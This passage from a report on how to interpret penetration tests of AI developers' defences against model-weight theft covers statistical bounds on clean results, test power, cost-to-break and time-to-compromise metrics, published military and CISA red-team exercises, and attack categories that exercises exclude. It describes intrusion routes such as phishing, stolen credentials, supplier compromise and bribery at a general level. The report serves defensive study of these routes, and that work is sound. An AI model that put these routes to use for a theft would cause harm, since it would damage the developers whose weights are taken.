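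This method works only if the exercise ended for a reason unrelated to how close the testers were to the weights. A fixed end date usually meets that condition. But if the developer repairs a critical flaw halfway through, as the European rules for banks allow, the repair may have stopped a team that was a day from reaching the weights. Treating that exercise like any other clean one would overstate the strength of the defences. Lardieri and colleagues report that some tests finished early because the system was so well hardened that nothing was getting through. In those cases the method could understate the strength of the defences, because a team that has run out of ideas would probably have gained less than usual from the remaining days.

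A report should give the reason each exercise stopped as well as its length, and should separately label any that ended because the defenders caught the testers. The defenders did well in those exercises, but a real attacker could come back later by another route.

### Illustration (a): several clean tests

Suppose a developer runs *n* comparable tests and all of them are clean. If the testers' chance of success in each test is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

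*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

At 95 percent confidence, a single clean test rules out almost nothing, because testers who would succeed 19 times out of 20 still fail once in 20. Even three clean tests are consistent with a team that has a 60 percent chance of success each time.

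The bound is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, so the real chance could be far lower. But the table shows that it takes many clean tests to provide strong evidence. A developer that ran one test every three years, the minimum for significant banks under EU law, would need 27 years to get from its first test to its tenth. By then its staff, software and models would have changed so much that the tests would no longer be comparable. If the same team ran every test, it would also repeatedly miss any path it didn't know how to look for.

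The bound also applies only to a single attempt. RAND's feasibility scores likewise describe a single operation, and RAND notes that if many operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success.

### Illustration (b): one clean test and a prior belief

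Most developers have results from only one or two tests, but they also have other information, such as known gaps in their defences. They can combine the two using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The important quantity is *test power*, the probability that an exercise would have reached the weights if the attacker of concern could reach them.

Suppose a security chief believes there is a 70 percent chance that a particular attacker could steal the weights. On that estimate, out of 100 developers in the same position, the attacker could steal the weights from 70 and would fail against the other 30. For simplicity, this example assumes that testers never succeed where the attacker would fail.

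If test power is 0.3, the testers reach the weights at 21 of the 70 vulnerable developers and miss the other 49. The 30 secure developers also get clean results. Of the 79 clean results, 49 belong to vulnerable developers, so the security chief's belief should fall from 70 to 62 percent. If test power is 0.8, the testers miss only 14 of the 70, which leaves 44 clean results, and the belief should fall to 32 percent.

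| Test power | Belief that theft is possible, after one clean test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 32% |

Both security chiefs could tell their boards that the testers did not reach the weights, although one has learned much more than the other. Power also depends on the attacker. An exercise might have a power of 0.8 for a criminal group at OC3 and 0.05 for a state's top-priority operation at OC5. A clean result would then be fairly good evidence that the weights are safe from the criminal group, but almost no evidence that they are safe from the state. This is a real problem at OC5, because *AI Security Priorities* finds that no commercial service can fully simulate an attacker at that level.

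The security chief could also repeat the test. Three independent clean tests, each with a power of 0.3, would lower the belief to 44 percent. If the same testers tried the same methods each time, the second and third tests would lower it much less.

The calculation depends on two numbers that nobody knows exactly. People can disagree about the initial 70 percent, and test power has to come from separate evidence about the testers, such as their record against similar systems. Writing the numbers down still helps, because it forces anyone who finds a clean result reassuring to say how likely the testers were to succeed against weak defences. (Lockheed Martin's testers use "test power" differently. Lardieri and colleagues give exploratory tests a power of 100 percent because a successful break-in confirms that the path is real. That figure covers false alarms and has no bearing on paths that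 the testers miss.)

### Illustration (c): from the testers' effort to the thief's

The third calculation uses effort. Suppose four testers work for 12 weeks, or 240 person-days, without reaching the weights. Suppose also that each person-day has the same small chance of success, regardless of who does the work or how much they have already done. If the success rate is λ per person-day, the chance of a clean test is e^(−240λ). This falls to 5 percent when λ is about 0.0125, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

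Suppose 50 attackers each work 250 days, for a total of 12,500 person-days. At the upper bound of 0.0125 successes per person-day, they could expect about 156 successes, and one would be enough to steal the model.

The figure of 156 is not a forecast, because a rate a thousand times lower is also compatible with the clean test and would give the same attacker about a 14 percent chance of at least one success. The test can't distinguish between an attacker who is nearly certain to succeed and one who will probably fail. To show with 95 percent confidence that this attacker's chance of theft is below 5 percent, the developer would need about 730,000 person-days of clean testing, or about 2,900 people working for a year.

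A clean result is also weak evidence of security against smaller attackers, though it is strongest for those who put in much less effort than the testers. Someone who spends the same 240 person-days as the testers could have up to a 95 percent chance of success, as in the first row of the table in illustration (a). For an attacker who spends only 24 person-days, the upper bound is 26 percent.

### Where the constant rate fails

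Littlewood and colleagues set out the constant-rate calculation and immediately questioned it. If the rate is constant, only the total effort counts. Few security specialists would accept the implication that a thousand amateurs who each spend a day on a system are as dangerous as a professional team that spends 1,000 person-days on it.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for the rate to fall as well as to rise. Attackers are likely to try their most promising ideas first, so later attempts should have a lower chance of success. But attackers also learn about the system from their failures, which should make later attempts better. The two effects might roughly cancel out, leaving the rate close to constant. Littlewood and colleagues left the question open and suggested that one way to investigate it would be controlled experiments in which recruited attackers try to break into a chosen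 system. They also raised the possibility that some systems would withstand unlimited effort, in which case extrapolating any constant rate would eventually give the wrong answer.

Swedish researchers ran such experiments by asking students to break into a computer system. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding out how the system works and rarely succeed. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have exhausted the known methods and must invent new ones, so successes become rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase were consistent with a constant breach rate. They averaged about four hours, according to the *Conference Report* on an earlier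 presentation of the work.

This supports the constant rate only for part of an attack. A well-defended AI developer should already have closed the routes that standard methods exploit, so an attacker may be able to steal its weights only in the innovative phase. A short exercise might end before the testers reach that phase. The person-days spent on it would then be evidence about known methods and have little bearing on an attacker who has the resources to invent new ones.

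Lardieri and colleagues give figures for a much longer test of a major defence system. The testers reported 153 findings in the first week, fewer in the second and third, and then more again in the fourth and eighth. They had 90 percent of their findings by week 16 of 26, and the last tenth cost ten times as much as the first tenth. This pattern fits a declining rate of discovery with large interruptions. But the figures count findings rather than thefts, and Lardieri and colleagues note that testers regularly discover critical risks late in a test. A developer that stopped when findings became rare would save money but might miss a critical attack path.

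A thief's rate may also differ from the testers' from the first day. Thieves can use bribery and other methods that testers' contracts forbid, and they may have better tools. The bound of 0.0125 does not apply to them unless someone can show that their person-days are no more productive than the testers'. In illustration (c), the attacker also spends 52 times as much effort as the testers did, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the amount of effort tested.

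### Cost to break

Some researchers have tried to measure security directly by the effort an attack requires. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Cryptographers already used the idea to judge codes. A thief who wants money has no reason to attempt an attack that costs at least $1,000 and gains only $100.

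Schechter proposed measuring this cost with rewards. To find an upper limit, someone offers a reward for a working attack on a product. If a tester accepts $10,000, say, a criminal could have bought the same attack for that price, so the cost to break is no more than $10,000. To find a lower limit, the product's maker offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would have a reason to report it, so the maker can then argue that the cost to break is at least the reward.

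Setting a high reward from the start could be expensive, because the maker would pay it for easy discoveries too. Schechter therefore suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A tester who finds something easily can't safely wait for a higher reward, since another tester might report it first.

The method improves on a conventional exercise by letting anyone with the talent try. Schechter wrote that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do", and thought the only reliable approach was to measure how hard real people find a system to break into. An AI developer could use the method by offering a large reward to anyone who reads a marker file stored beside the weights.

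The lower limit would be hard to defend in that setting. It covers only people who would rather claim the reward than use the attack, which excludes intelligence agencies. Honest testers also have to stay within the law and the terms of the offer, so an unclaimed reward doesn't show whether burglary or extortion would work. Many would not start if they expected months of unpaid work and a small chance of payment. The size of the reward also matters. RSA, a maker of encryption products, offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. An unclaimed reward of that size would be little evidence that a model that cost $78 million to train is safe from theft.

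### Mean time to compromise

A second proposal estimates the time an attacker would need, without requiring anyone to carry out the attack. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, developed it at Idaho National Laboratory for industrial control systems. They wanted the average time for an attacker of a given skill to gain a given level of access to one component, assuming a steady effort. The answer depends on which of three situations the attacker faces:

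- If the component has a known vulnerability and the attacker already has a working tool for it, the average time is one day.
- If there is a known vulnerability but no tool to hand, the attacker has to find or write one. Each attempt takes 5.8 days on average.
- If no known vulnerability is usable, the attacker must wait for a new one or discover it. This takes an expert 21 days on average, and less skilled attackers longer.

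The probability that the attacker already has a tool that works on the component is 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*), where *v* is the number of vulnerabilities on the component, *m* is the number of tools the attacker has, and *k* is the total number of known vulnerabilities (9,447 in the team's database). The team assigned 450 tools to an expert and 50 to a novice.

In their case study, the most exposed component of a small control system had 19 relevant vulnerabilities, so an expert had about a 60 percent chance of already holding a suitable tool. The average time was 2.9 days (0.6 × 1 day with a tool plus 0.4 × 5.8 days without one). After security improvements, 11 vulnerabilities remained, the chance of holding a tool fell to about 41 percent, and the average time rose to 3.8 days.

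| Attacker | Original system | Improved system | No known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

The improvements removed 86 percent of the serious vulnerabilities a scanner had found across the whole system, but only 42 percent of those on the most exposed component. The paper estimates that they increased the time an attacker would need by 13 to 30 percent, although its figures for a novice imply more than 40 percent. In either case, a manager who counted repairs would have greatly overestimated the gain in security, because an attacker needs only the easiest path.

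The estimates in days deserve little trust. McQueen and colleagues said that they had not validated them, that they chose the one-day figure somewhat arbitrarily, and that the formula unrealistically assumes tools are spread evenly across vulnerabilities. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the measure because of mathematical and methodological shortcomings. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* instead divides a system into zones and uses biological models of predators to represent how an attacker moves between them. This method is meant for comparing security designs, a more modest aim than predicting when a theft will happen.

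A weakness of the original formula for model weights is that once a component has no known vulnerabilities, the estimate for an expert is always 21 days, however good the other defences are. A developer with strict limits on outgoing data would get the same figure as one with none. Times from actual exercises avoid this problem, provided the developer treats clean results as censored, meaning that they give only a minimum time to compromise.

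### Attackers who already own the tools

RAND objects to using the cost of an attack to measure security against states, because states routinely build capabilities they can use many times. For example, it might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take control of a computer through its Chrome browser. A state that already has this capability can attack again for much less than it spent on developing the tools and carrying out the first attack.

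Schechter anticipated part of this in a footnote to the example of the $1,000 attack, which assumes that the adversary can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Cost to break is therefore a reasonable guide when the attacker is a criminal who must buy or build something for a single job, but a poor one when the attacker is an intelligence agency with many targets. If the agency used its $500,000 tool against 50 organisations, the cost per target would be $10,000.

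Defenders of the measure could reply that the relevant figure for a state is the added effort and risk of one more attack, and that this is not zero. Every use of a secret tool risks exposing it, and a software maker that learns of the flaw it exploits can repair it for all its customers. An intruder with a general tool also still has to learn, for each developer, where the weights are kept, how the internal software works and how to get a large file past the output limits. If testers logged the days they spend on this work separately from the days they spend building general tools, they could better estimate how much work remains for an attacker who already has the tools.

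This reply makes cost a usable measure only if the developer can estimate how much a state already has, and states keep that secret. The same uncertainty affects the person-days in illustration (c). Testers may spend 100 of their 240 person-days building a tool that an intelligence agency finished years ago, so the agency would start the attack with that work already done.

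## What published exercises in other sectors found

Estimating test power requires some record of skilled testers' results against real organisations. The most detailed public accounts come from the US military, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency and British financial regulators. None of their exercises targeted model weights, but several had a similar goal of reaching a few sensitive systems deep inside a large network.

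### Tests of military systems

On 9 June 1997, a 25-member red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) began breaking into the computer networks of the US Department of Defense. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) describes the exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, as the first high-level test of whether the US military was ready for a cyber attack. The team had spent three and a half months studying the networks and choosing targets, and lawyers allowed it to use only commercially available equipment and software. The planners set aside two weeks for the attack, with the option of two more, but the team needed only four days.

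On the first day, the testers got into the command centre that would transmit the president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password, and some had passwords like "12345". The hardest target was a server belonging to the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate. A tester finally phoned the office, pretending to be from the IT department, and the person who answered gave out the password.

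According to the declassified military briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, planners only simulated the attacks on power and telephone systems, but the testing team did break into defence computers. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes the team's chief targeting officer as saying that the team used only about 30 percent of what it could have used. He and the team's leader have campaigned for years to have the records declassified. Both have an interest in the exercise's reputation, and outsiders can't fully check their account because the government has released only part of the record.

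Two decades later, the US Government Accountability Office found that many newer military systems were also easy to break into. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examines tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing had vulnerabilities that could have endangered a mission. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

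A Pentagon test official objected to that last figure, telling GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on an attack, so it makes no real difference whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to break. The same objection applies to a result such as "weights reached in nine days". Nine days and thirty days are both short to a patient attacker, so the difference matters mainly if the defenders would notice the intruder in the extra three weeks.

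Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically close to the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship. An AI developer's defenses could be uneven in the same way, and a single overall grade would hide that.

The weapon tests probably make finished systems look more vulnerable than they are, because the manufacturers still had time to fix the problems found. Some programme officials also thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information than an adversary would. The test organisations and the NSA replied that this information made up for limits on the testers' time and money that real adversaries don't face.

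### Reaching the most sensitive systems

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published accounts of several exercises, including ones that did not go entirely to plan. CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 that a large infrastructure organisation had requested. The organisation already tested itself regularly and invested in fixing the problems it found. CISA's team started from the public internet and found nothing easy to exploit among more than three million addresses.

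The testers therefore sent deceptive emails to seven employees. Two responded, which gave the testers access to workstations at two sites. They then used a second round of emails and a badly configured server to take over the organisation's *domain*, the system of accounts and permissions that controls most of its Windows computers. This let them impersonate employees and move between sites.

The testers aimed to reach two sensitive business systems and reached neither. A request for a second proof of identity blocked them from one, and they ran out of time before they could try a promising plan for the other. The result was technically clean, but a board told only that the testers had missed their objective would not know that they had taken over much of the surrounding network undetected.

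In 2023, CISA ran a longer exercise, called SILENTSHIELD, at a large federal agency. The testers imitated a hostile state and attacked for about five months without warning the defenders, then worked with them for another three. The testers got in through a known flaw in a public web server. After they reported it to their contacts there, agency staff took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

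The web server gave the testers access to many sensitive systems, but not to the agency's Windows network. They got into that network by phishing an employee. They then found a file on a shared drive in which a former employee had left the passwords for several powerful accounts. Two of those passwords were more than eight years old. The testers took over the domain and reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. They also entered another government organisation's network through a trusted connection.

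The third exercise, in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, also lasted about three months and involved an infrastructure organisation. The testers knew nothing about its technology at the start. They sent emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran the malicious files, but a security measure blocked the files. The testers then found a hidden way to run commands on a public web server. The organisation believed it was left over from earlier testing by outside security researchers.

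The testers controlled the domain about two weeks after getting in. They then reached several sensitive systems, including administrators' workstations. They could tamper with data from the organisation's industrial equipment, but never found a way into the network that equipment was on.

| Target | Starting position | Length of attack | Was the objective reached? | Did defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
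| US military, 1997 | Remote, with some help on site | 4 days | Yes | A few did, and one responded effectively |
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Public internet | Within a 3-month exercise | No | No |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Public internet | About 5 months | Yes | They saw traces but not the full attack |
| Infrastructure organisation, published 2024 | Public internet | Within a 3-month exercise | In part | Yes, after the testers reported a flaw |

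For model weights, the most useful comparison is between the federal agency and the two infrastructure organisations. Testers gained control of the domain in all three cases. At the agency this was enough to reach the most sensitive servers, but at the infrastructure organisations some systems had further defences that held until the exercise ended. Neither infrastructure exercise shows how much longer those defences would have held. An AI developer should therefore expect a capable attacker to take over its ordinary office network at some point, and should aim to keep the systems that hold the weights secure when that happens.

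### What the defenders noticed

Near the end of the 2022 exercise, the testers stopped hiding and took 13 actions meant to provoke a response. Ten drew no response, including the creation of a new account with full control of the domain. In the other three cases, staff isolated a computer because it had run a large search of the organisation's directory, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA nevertheless described the organisation's security as mature.

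The federal agency's defenders also failed to uncover the attack, but their systems picked up parts of it. Security software quarantined several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity without the security operations centre knowing. The testers could see that someone was looking for them, so they moved.

If detection means that software produced an alert, the agency did fairly well against some of the tools. But it took five months, and an explanation from the testers, for someone to understand that an intruder was in the network. This second measure is better for judging the risk of theft, because an alert that nobody reads does not stop an intruder from taking files.

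GAO found the same problem in weapon tests. One system correctly flagged the testers' activity as suspicious, but operators ignored its warning light because it was always red. Operators of another system did not suspect an attack when testers forced it to restart, because it often crashed anyway. In another test, nobody noticed the testers even though they were deliberately conspicuous.

Those are individual cases, but the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion about its assessments in fiscal year 2019. It found that defenders rarely both detected a break-in or disruption quickly and dealt with it effectively, and said this was consistent with earlier years. The finding is seven years old and may not describe the Pentagon's current defences.

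The defenders in the exercise published in 2024 were more successful. After the testers reported the flaw they had used to get in, security staff began searching the network and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the testers from all but four machines and delayed their progress towards the sensitive systems. The testers and their contacts in the organisation then asked the defenders to stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw.

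This exercise is hard to score. The defenders might not have started looking without the testers' report, so the result could overstate their ability. But they might have removed the testers completely if they had been allowed to continue.

Some of these exercises also included large data transfers, which should be the easiest part of a weight theft to notice. In the 2022 exercise, the testers sent out 1 GB of mock sensitive data and got no reaction. At the federal agency, a bug in the testers' software generated 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. One team in the weapon tests downloaded 100 GB.

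A thief who could send out 8 GB every afternoon would need about 31 afternoons to copy a 250 GB model. But the agency let most of its computers connect to large parts of the internet, and in the 2022 exercise most servers had no restrictions on outgoing traffic. These cases show the risk to developers that rely on someone noticing a large transfer. A developer that enforced the output limits RAND recommends would be much better protected.

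### Ordinary weaknesses and slow repairs

Most of the weaknesses in these exercises were ordinary, and few of the testers' successes depended on flaws that nobody knew about. Testers found simple passwords in 1997, unchanged default passwords in the weapon tests and a file full of passwords in 2023. They also benefited from old software, accounts with more rights than their owners needed, and connections between networks that should have been separate. A criminal group could exploit many of the same weaknesses, so a developer with them is exposed to far more than a handful of intelligence agencies.

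Banks have the same difficulty, despite close supervision and more than ten years of CBEST tests. UK regulators wrote in their 2025 findings that the tests "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) reports that the findings came out in January 2026 and set no new requirements.

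Persistent security gaps could mean that financial firms are slow to fix them, that testers examine different firms each year, or that testers find new gaps after the old ones are fixed. The Bank of England pools findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets, so readers can't follow one firm from test to test.

GAO provides more direct evidence about repairs. In one weapon test, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. Both cases are striking, and the average programme may have done better.

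Slow repair also occurs outside weapons systems and with weaknesses that testers did not find. A more recent GAO review found that by July 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs had left two high-risk vulnerabilities open for 17 to 21 months, although its own policy allowed 60 days.

In the exercise CISA published in 2024, the organisation's security staff had already reported a serious flaw in the web server that the testers later broke into. The organisation's leaders had given the repair a low priority because they underestimated how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. The number of findings in a test is therefore a poor indicator of security on its own, since a developer could discover more weaknesses every year while leaving the important ones unfixed.

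### How often capable testers succeed

In all four exercises in the table, testers got deep into the target's main network. They fully reached their objective in two, partly reached it in one and failed in one. Nearly all the operationally tested weapon programmes had serious vulnerabilities. CISA says that its teams commonly gain access to a Windows network's central directory, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. This remark is useful because it covers most of the agency's exercises, including unpublished ones.

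Four cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 47 percent.

The exercises CISA publishes are not a random sample. CISA publishes accounts of exercises so that other organisations can learn from them, and an exercise in which the testers failed to break in would offer fewer lessons. Suppose an agency ran 20 exercises, broke into the main network in 10, and published three of those 10. The published exercises would have a success rate of 100 percent, while the real rate was 50 percent.

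Selection can also make published results look better than is typical. The two infrastructure organisations asked to be tested, which suggests that they took security more seriously than many others. Private firms rarely publish their results, and they have more reason to announce a clean result than an embarrassing one. Even regulators have been cautious about publishing. The FCA, a UK financial regulator, described one edition of the CBEST findings as the first to be published in full.

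This problem affects the weapon tests less, because GAO had access to test reports that the Pentagon did not publish and its main finding covers nearly all the programmes that had operational tests. The finding still leaves out programmes that had no test, and it counts programmes with serious vulnerabilities, which is an easier criterion to meet than attackers reaching a particular objective.

After allowing for all this, it seems likely that capable testers usually get well inside a large organisation if they have several weeks or months. A security chief could reasonably put the chance at 70 percent before a first test. Results for separately protected systems deep inside the network are mixed, and there are too few to support any percentage. Model weights should have this separate protection, but an AI developer can't assume that they do until someone has tested it.

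It is harder to establish how often testers succeed in organisations that pass audits, because none of these sources compares organisations that passed with ones that failed. Several do show that an organisation can have good paperwork and poor security. Many of the weapon programme officials who spoke to GAO thought their systems were secure and cited the security measures they had put in place, including some officials whose systems had never been tested. One system properly limited what each type of user could do but did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

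Officials told GAO that such measures are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration test results are better indicators of security than compliance documents. This view is reasonable, but audits may still be useful. In the 2022 exercise, the organisation's strong service account passwords and few openings to the internet slowed the testers down.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends government-led tests of AI infrastructure, which could provide a better base rate for AI developers. That would require publishing at least a summary of every test, including those that found no weaknesses.

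### Whether results predict real breaches

The best-documented case of a breach after a test also comes from the US military. In February 1998, eight months after Eligible Receiver, intruders used a well-known flaw to break into Department of Defense computers across the country. The military named the incident SOLAR SUNRISE and at first could not tell whether the intrusions were preparation for a larger attack. The FBI traced them to two 16-year-old boys in California, and Israeli police later arrested a suspected accomplice.

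*Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* lists the incident as having "Confirmed ELIGIBLE RECEIVER findings". In both the exercise and the incident, the military had inadequate warning and detection, struggled to identify the attackers and was too disorganised to respond well. Kaplan writes that during the exercise the testers also came across real intruders, using French internet addresses, who were breaking into the same networks.

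But the exercise identified weaknesses and did not forecast a particular breach. An Air Force centre had detected frequent break-ins at military networks for some time before 1997, so another within a year was likely whatever the testers found. The case does support the more modest conclusion that when a team succeeds easily with ordinary tools, much less capable attackers may be able to succeed too.

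The federal agency's case is more ambiguous. CISA says an unknown third party exploited the flaw its testers had used on the web server, but does not make clear whether this happened at the same agency. If it did, the testers and a real attacker found the same way in at about the same time.

Individual cases can't settle whether test results predict breaches. A proper study would test many organisations, follow them for several years and compare the breach rates of those where testers succeeded with those where they failed. Undetected breaches and repairs would both distort the comparison. An organisation that fixes every weakness the testers used may avoid a breach that the test had correctly shown to be possible, which could make the test look like a poor predictor.

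A high success rate would also make a successful test less informative. Suppose 20 percent of organisations will suffer a serious breach, and testers succeed at 95 percent of those organisations and at 90 percent of the others. A successful test would raise the estimated chance of a breach from 20 to only 21 percent, while a clean result would lower it to 11 percent. If real tests behave like this, the time taken, the milestones reached and the defenders' response are probably better predictors of a breach than whether the testers got in.

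Sending two independent teams against the same target would also help show how much a result depends on who does the testing. The closest example is again the federal agency. Its defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and evaded nearly all of the defenders' detection, so the internal teams' results would have made the agency's defences look much stronger than CISA's did. The comparison is informal, since the teams did not have the same objective, time or conditions.

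None of these sources contains a systematic study of either kind. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, treats much of the groundwork as still to be done. It ranks standards for rigorous red-teaming, calibrated to particular adversaries, as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and could benefit if others adopt the recommendation. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked whether the evidence supported the paper's proposals.

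## What the testers were not allowed to attack

A thief who wants a model's weights could bribe an engineer, threaten the engineer's family or break into the company that maintains the developer's air conditioning, but testers may not do any of these things. Every exercise has exclusions, so even when a highly skilled team fails to reach the weights, its failure provides no evidence about the routes it was not allowed to try.

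### Why exercises leave things out

The firmest limit is legal, because breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, and a developer can give permission only for systems it controls. Cloud providers generally let customers attack the machines those customers rent, but not the shared systems underneath. A developer also cannot authorise an attack on a chip maker, a software supplier or an outside payroll company, though it can ask them to take part.

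Other limits protect people. A guard might injure a tester who climbs a fence at night, and no reputable company would let testers threaten its staff. To protect employees' privacy, testers also avoid their personal phones, email accounts and homes, all of which real attackers use. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which attackers recorded an employee's keystrokes on a home computer, then used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material.

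Developers also exclude attacks that could interrupt customers' service or ruin a long training run. This probably makes the test less informative about theft than the other exclusions do, because a thief who wants to stay unnoticed also has good reason to avoid such disruption.

These reasons are sound, but they have little to do with how often real attackers use a method.

### Coverage by attack category

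RAND's nine categories of attack provide a checklist. The ratings below are for an ordinary exercise, which lasts a few weeks or months and targets the developer's own systems mainly over the internet. Testers may send deceptive emails but may not use bribery, threats or attacks on suppliers. Some exercises cover more.

| Category | Does an ordinary exercise test it? | What it usually leaves out |
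|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Partly | Large stocks of flaws that nobody has reported |
| Compromising existing credentials | Fully, on company systems | Employees' personal devices and accounts |
| Undermining the access control system | Partly | Hidden weaknesses in suppliers' encryption and login products |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Fully, if the scope includes every copy of the weights | Systems the developer forgot or thought unimportant |
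| AI-specific attacks | Partly | Extraction, distillation, tampering by suppliers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Not at all, as a rule | Wiretaps, signals from equipment, isolated networks |
| Unauthorised physical access | Partly | Homes, hotel rooms, any use of force |
| Supply chain attacks | Not at all | Suppliers' own systems and products |
| Human intelligence | Not at all | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

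Testers routinely exploit known software flaws, and a good team may discover a new one, but a state can have many more. RAND points to a Chinese law that requires people who find flaws to tell the state first, and expects the Chinese government to know about most flaws reported from China before they are fixed. An attacker who knows of 50 undisclosed flaws can overcome monitoring software and modest layers of defence that might stop an attacker who knows of two.

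Exercises are best at testing how well a developer protects its credentials. Testers can deceive staff, guess passwords, look for exposed ones and widen the access they gain, much as a criminal would. They can also search for flaws in the developer's own login system, but they usually have to assume that the products it relies on are secure.

Whether an exercise covers the fourth category depends on how the developer defines its scope. RAND describes how attackers got at backups of Uber's user data, which the company kept in a less secure environment outside its live service. A test of the live service alone would have missed those backups.

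How well a test covers AI-specific attacks depends largely on the team. *AI Security Priorities* warns that traditional red teams may overlook the systems that run models for users and the access controls around checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Extraction and distillation work through ordinary requests to the model, so a developer has to test for them separately.

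Few commercial teams tap cables or measure the signals that equipment gives off. The automated escape test that RAND recommends at SL4 covers part of this category. One expert told RAND that on classified networks with such tests, unintended communication with the outside occurred about 300 times a year.

Physical tests usually stop at the office or data centre door, or a little way inside it. Tests barely cover the supply chain, although the attackers who stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target first broke into its heating and cooling contractor. At SL3, RAND wants developers to check that any supplier that might have access to sensitive material is as secure as they are. A supplier's own test results could help them do this.

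Human intelligence attacks are the hardest category to test ethically. RAND suggests that security staff approach employees in suspicious ways to see whether the employees report it. At SL4, it also suggests occasional integrity tests. RAND considers it unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, though some kinds do deter it.

### Why the gaps matter

The exclusions are more than a minor problem because RAND's feasibility scores suggest that the excluded methods are not limited to the most exotic attackers. RAND scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them.

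For OC3, the class that includes criminal gangs, 13 of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5. Ordinary exercises usually exclude five of those 13: bribery, extortion and three kinds of supply chain attack. The exclusions therefore matter to developers that worry only about criminals, as well as to those that worry about spies.

Human weaknesses are even more prominent in a later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Experts consulted for it rated human intelligence operations and other threats outside computing as highly feasible ways for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to steal the techniques used to build models. This applies only partly to weights, because an employee can reveal a technique in conversation but would have to copy the weights, which can take up a terabyte.

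The experts RAND interviewed about weights largely agreed on how feasible ordinary digital attacks were, but their answers varied widely on attacks involving physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and eavesdropping. Exercises produce most of their evidence about the digital attacks, and so provide little on the questions where experts disagree and a board most needs help.

Good results in the categories that testers cover can't reassure a board about the categories they don't cover because, as RAND warns, strength in one category does not offset a gap in another.

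Exclusions also cap test power. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 developers are vulnerable to a particular attacker. Suppose that at 28 of the 70, the attacker could use a route that is also open to testers, and at the other 42 only bribery or a compromised supplier would work. Perfect testers would succeed at the 28 and get clean results at the remaining 72, so test power would be 0.4. A clean result would lower the estimated chance that theft is possible from 70 percent to only 58 percent. Because these testers are already perfect, raising test power above 0.4 would require a wider scope.

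The ceiling may also fall over time. If a developer fixes everything its testers find, it closes the permitted routes first, and the excluded routes make up a growing share of those left.

### Attacks feasible only for states

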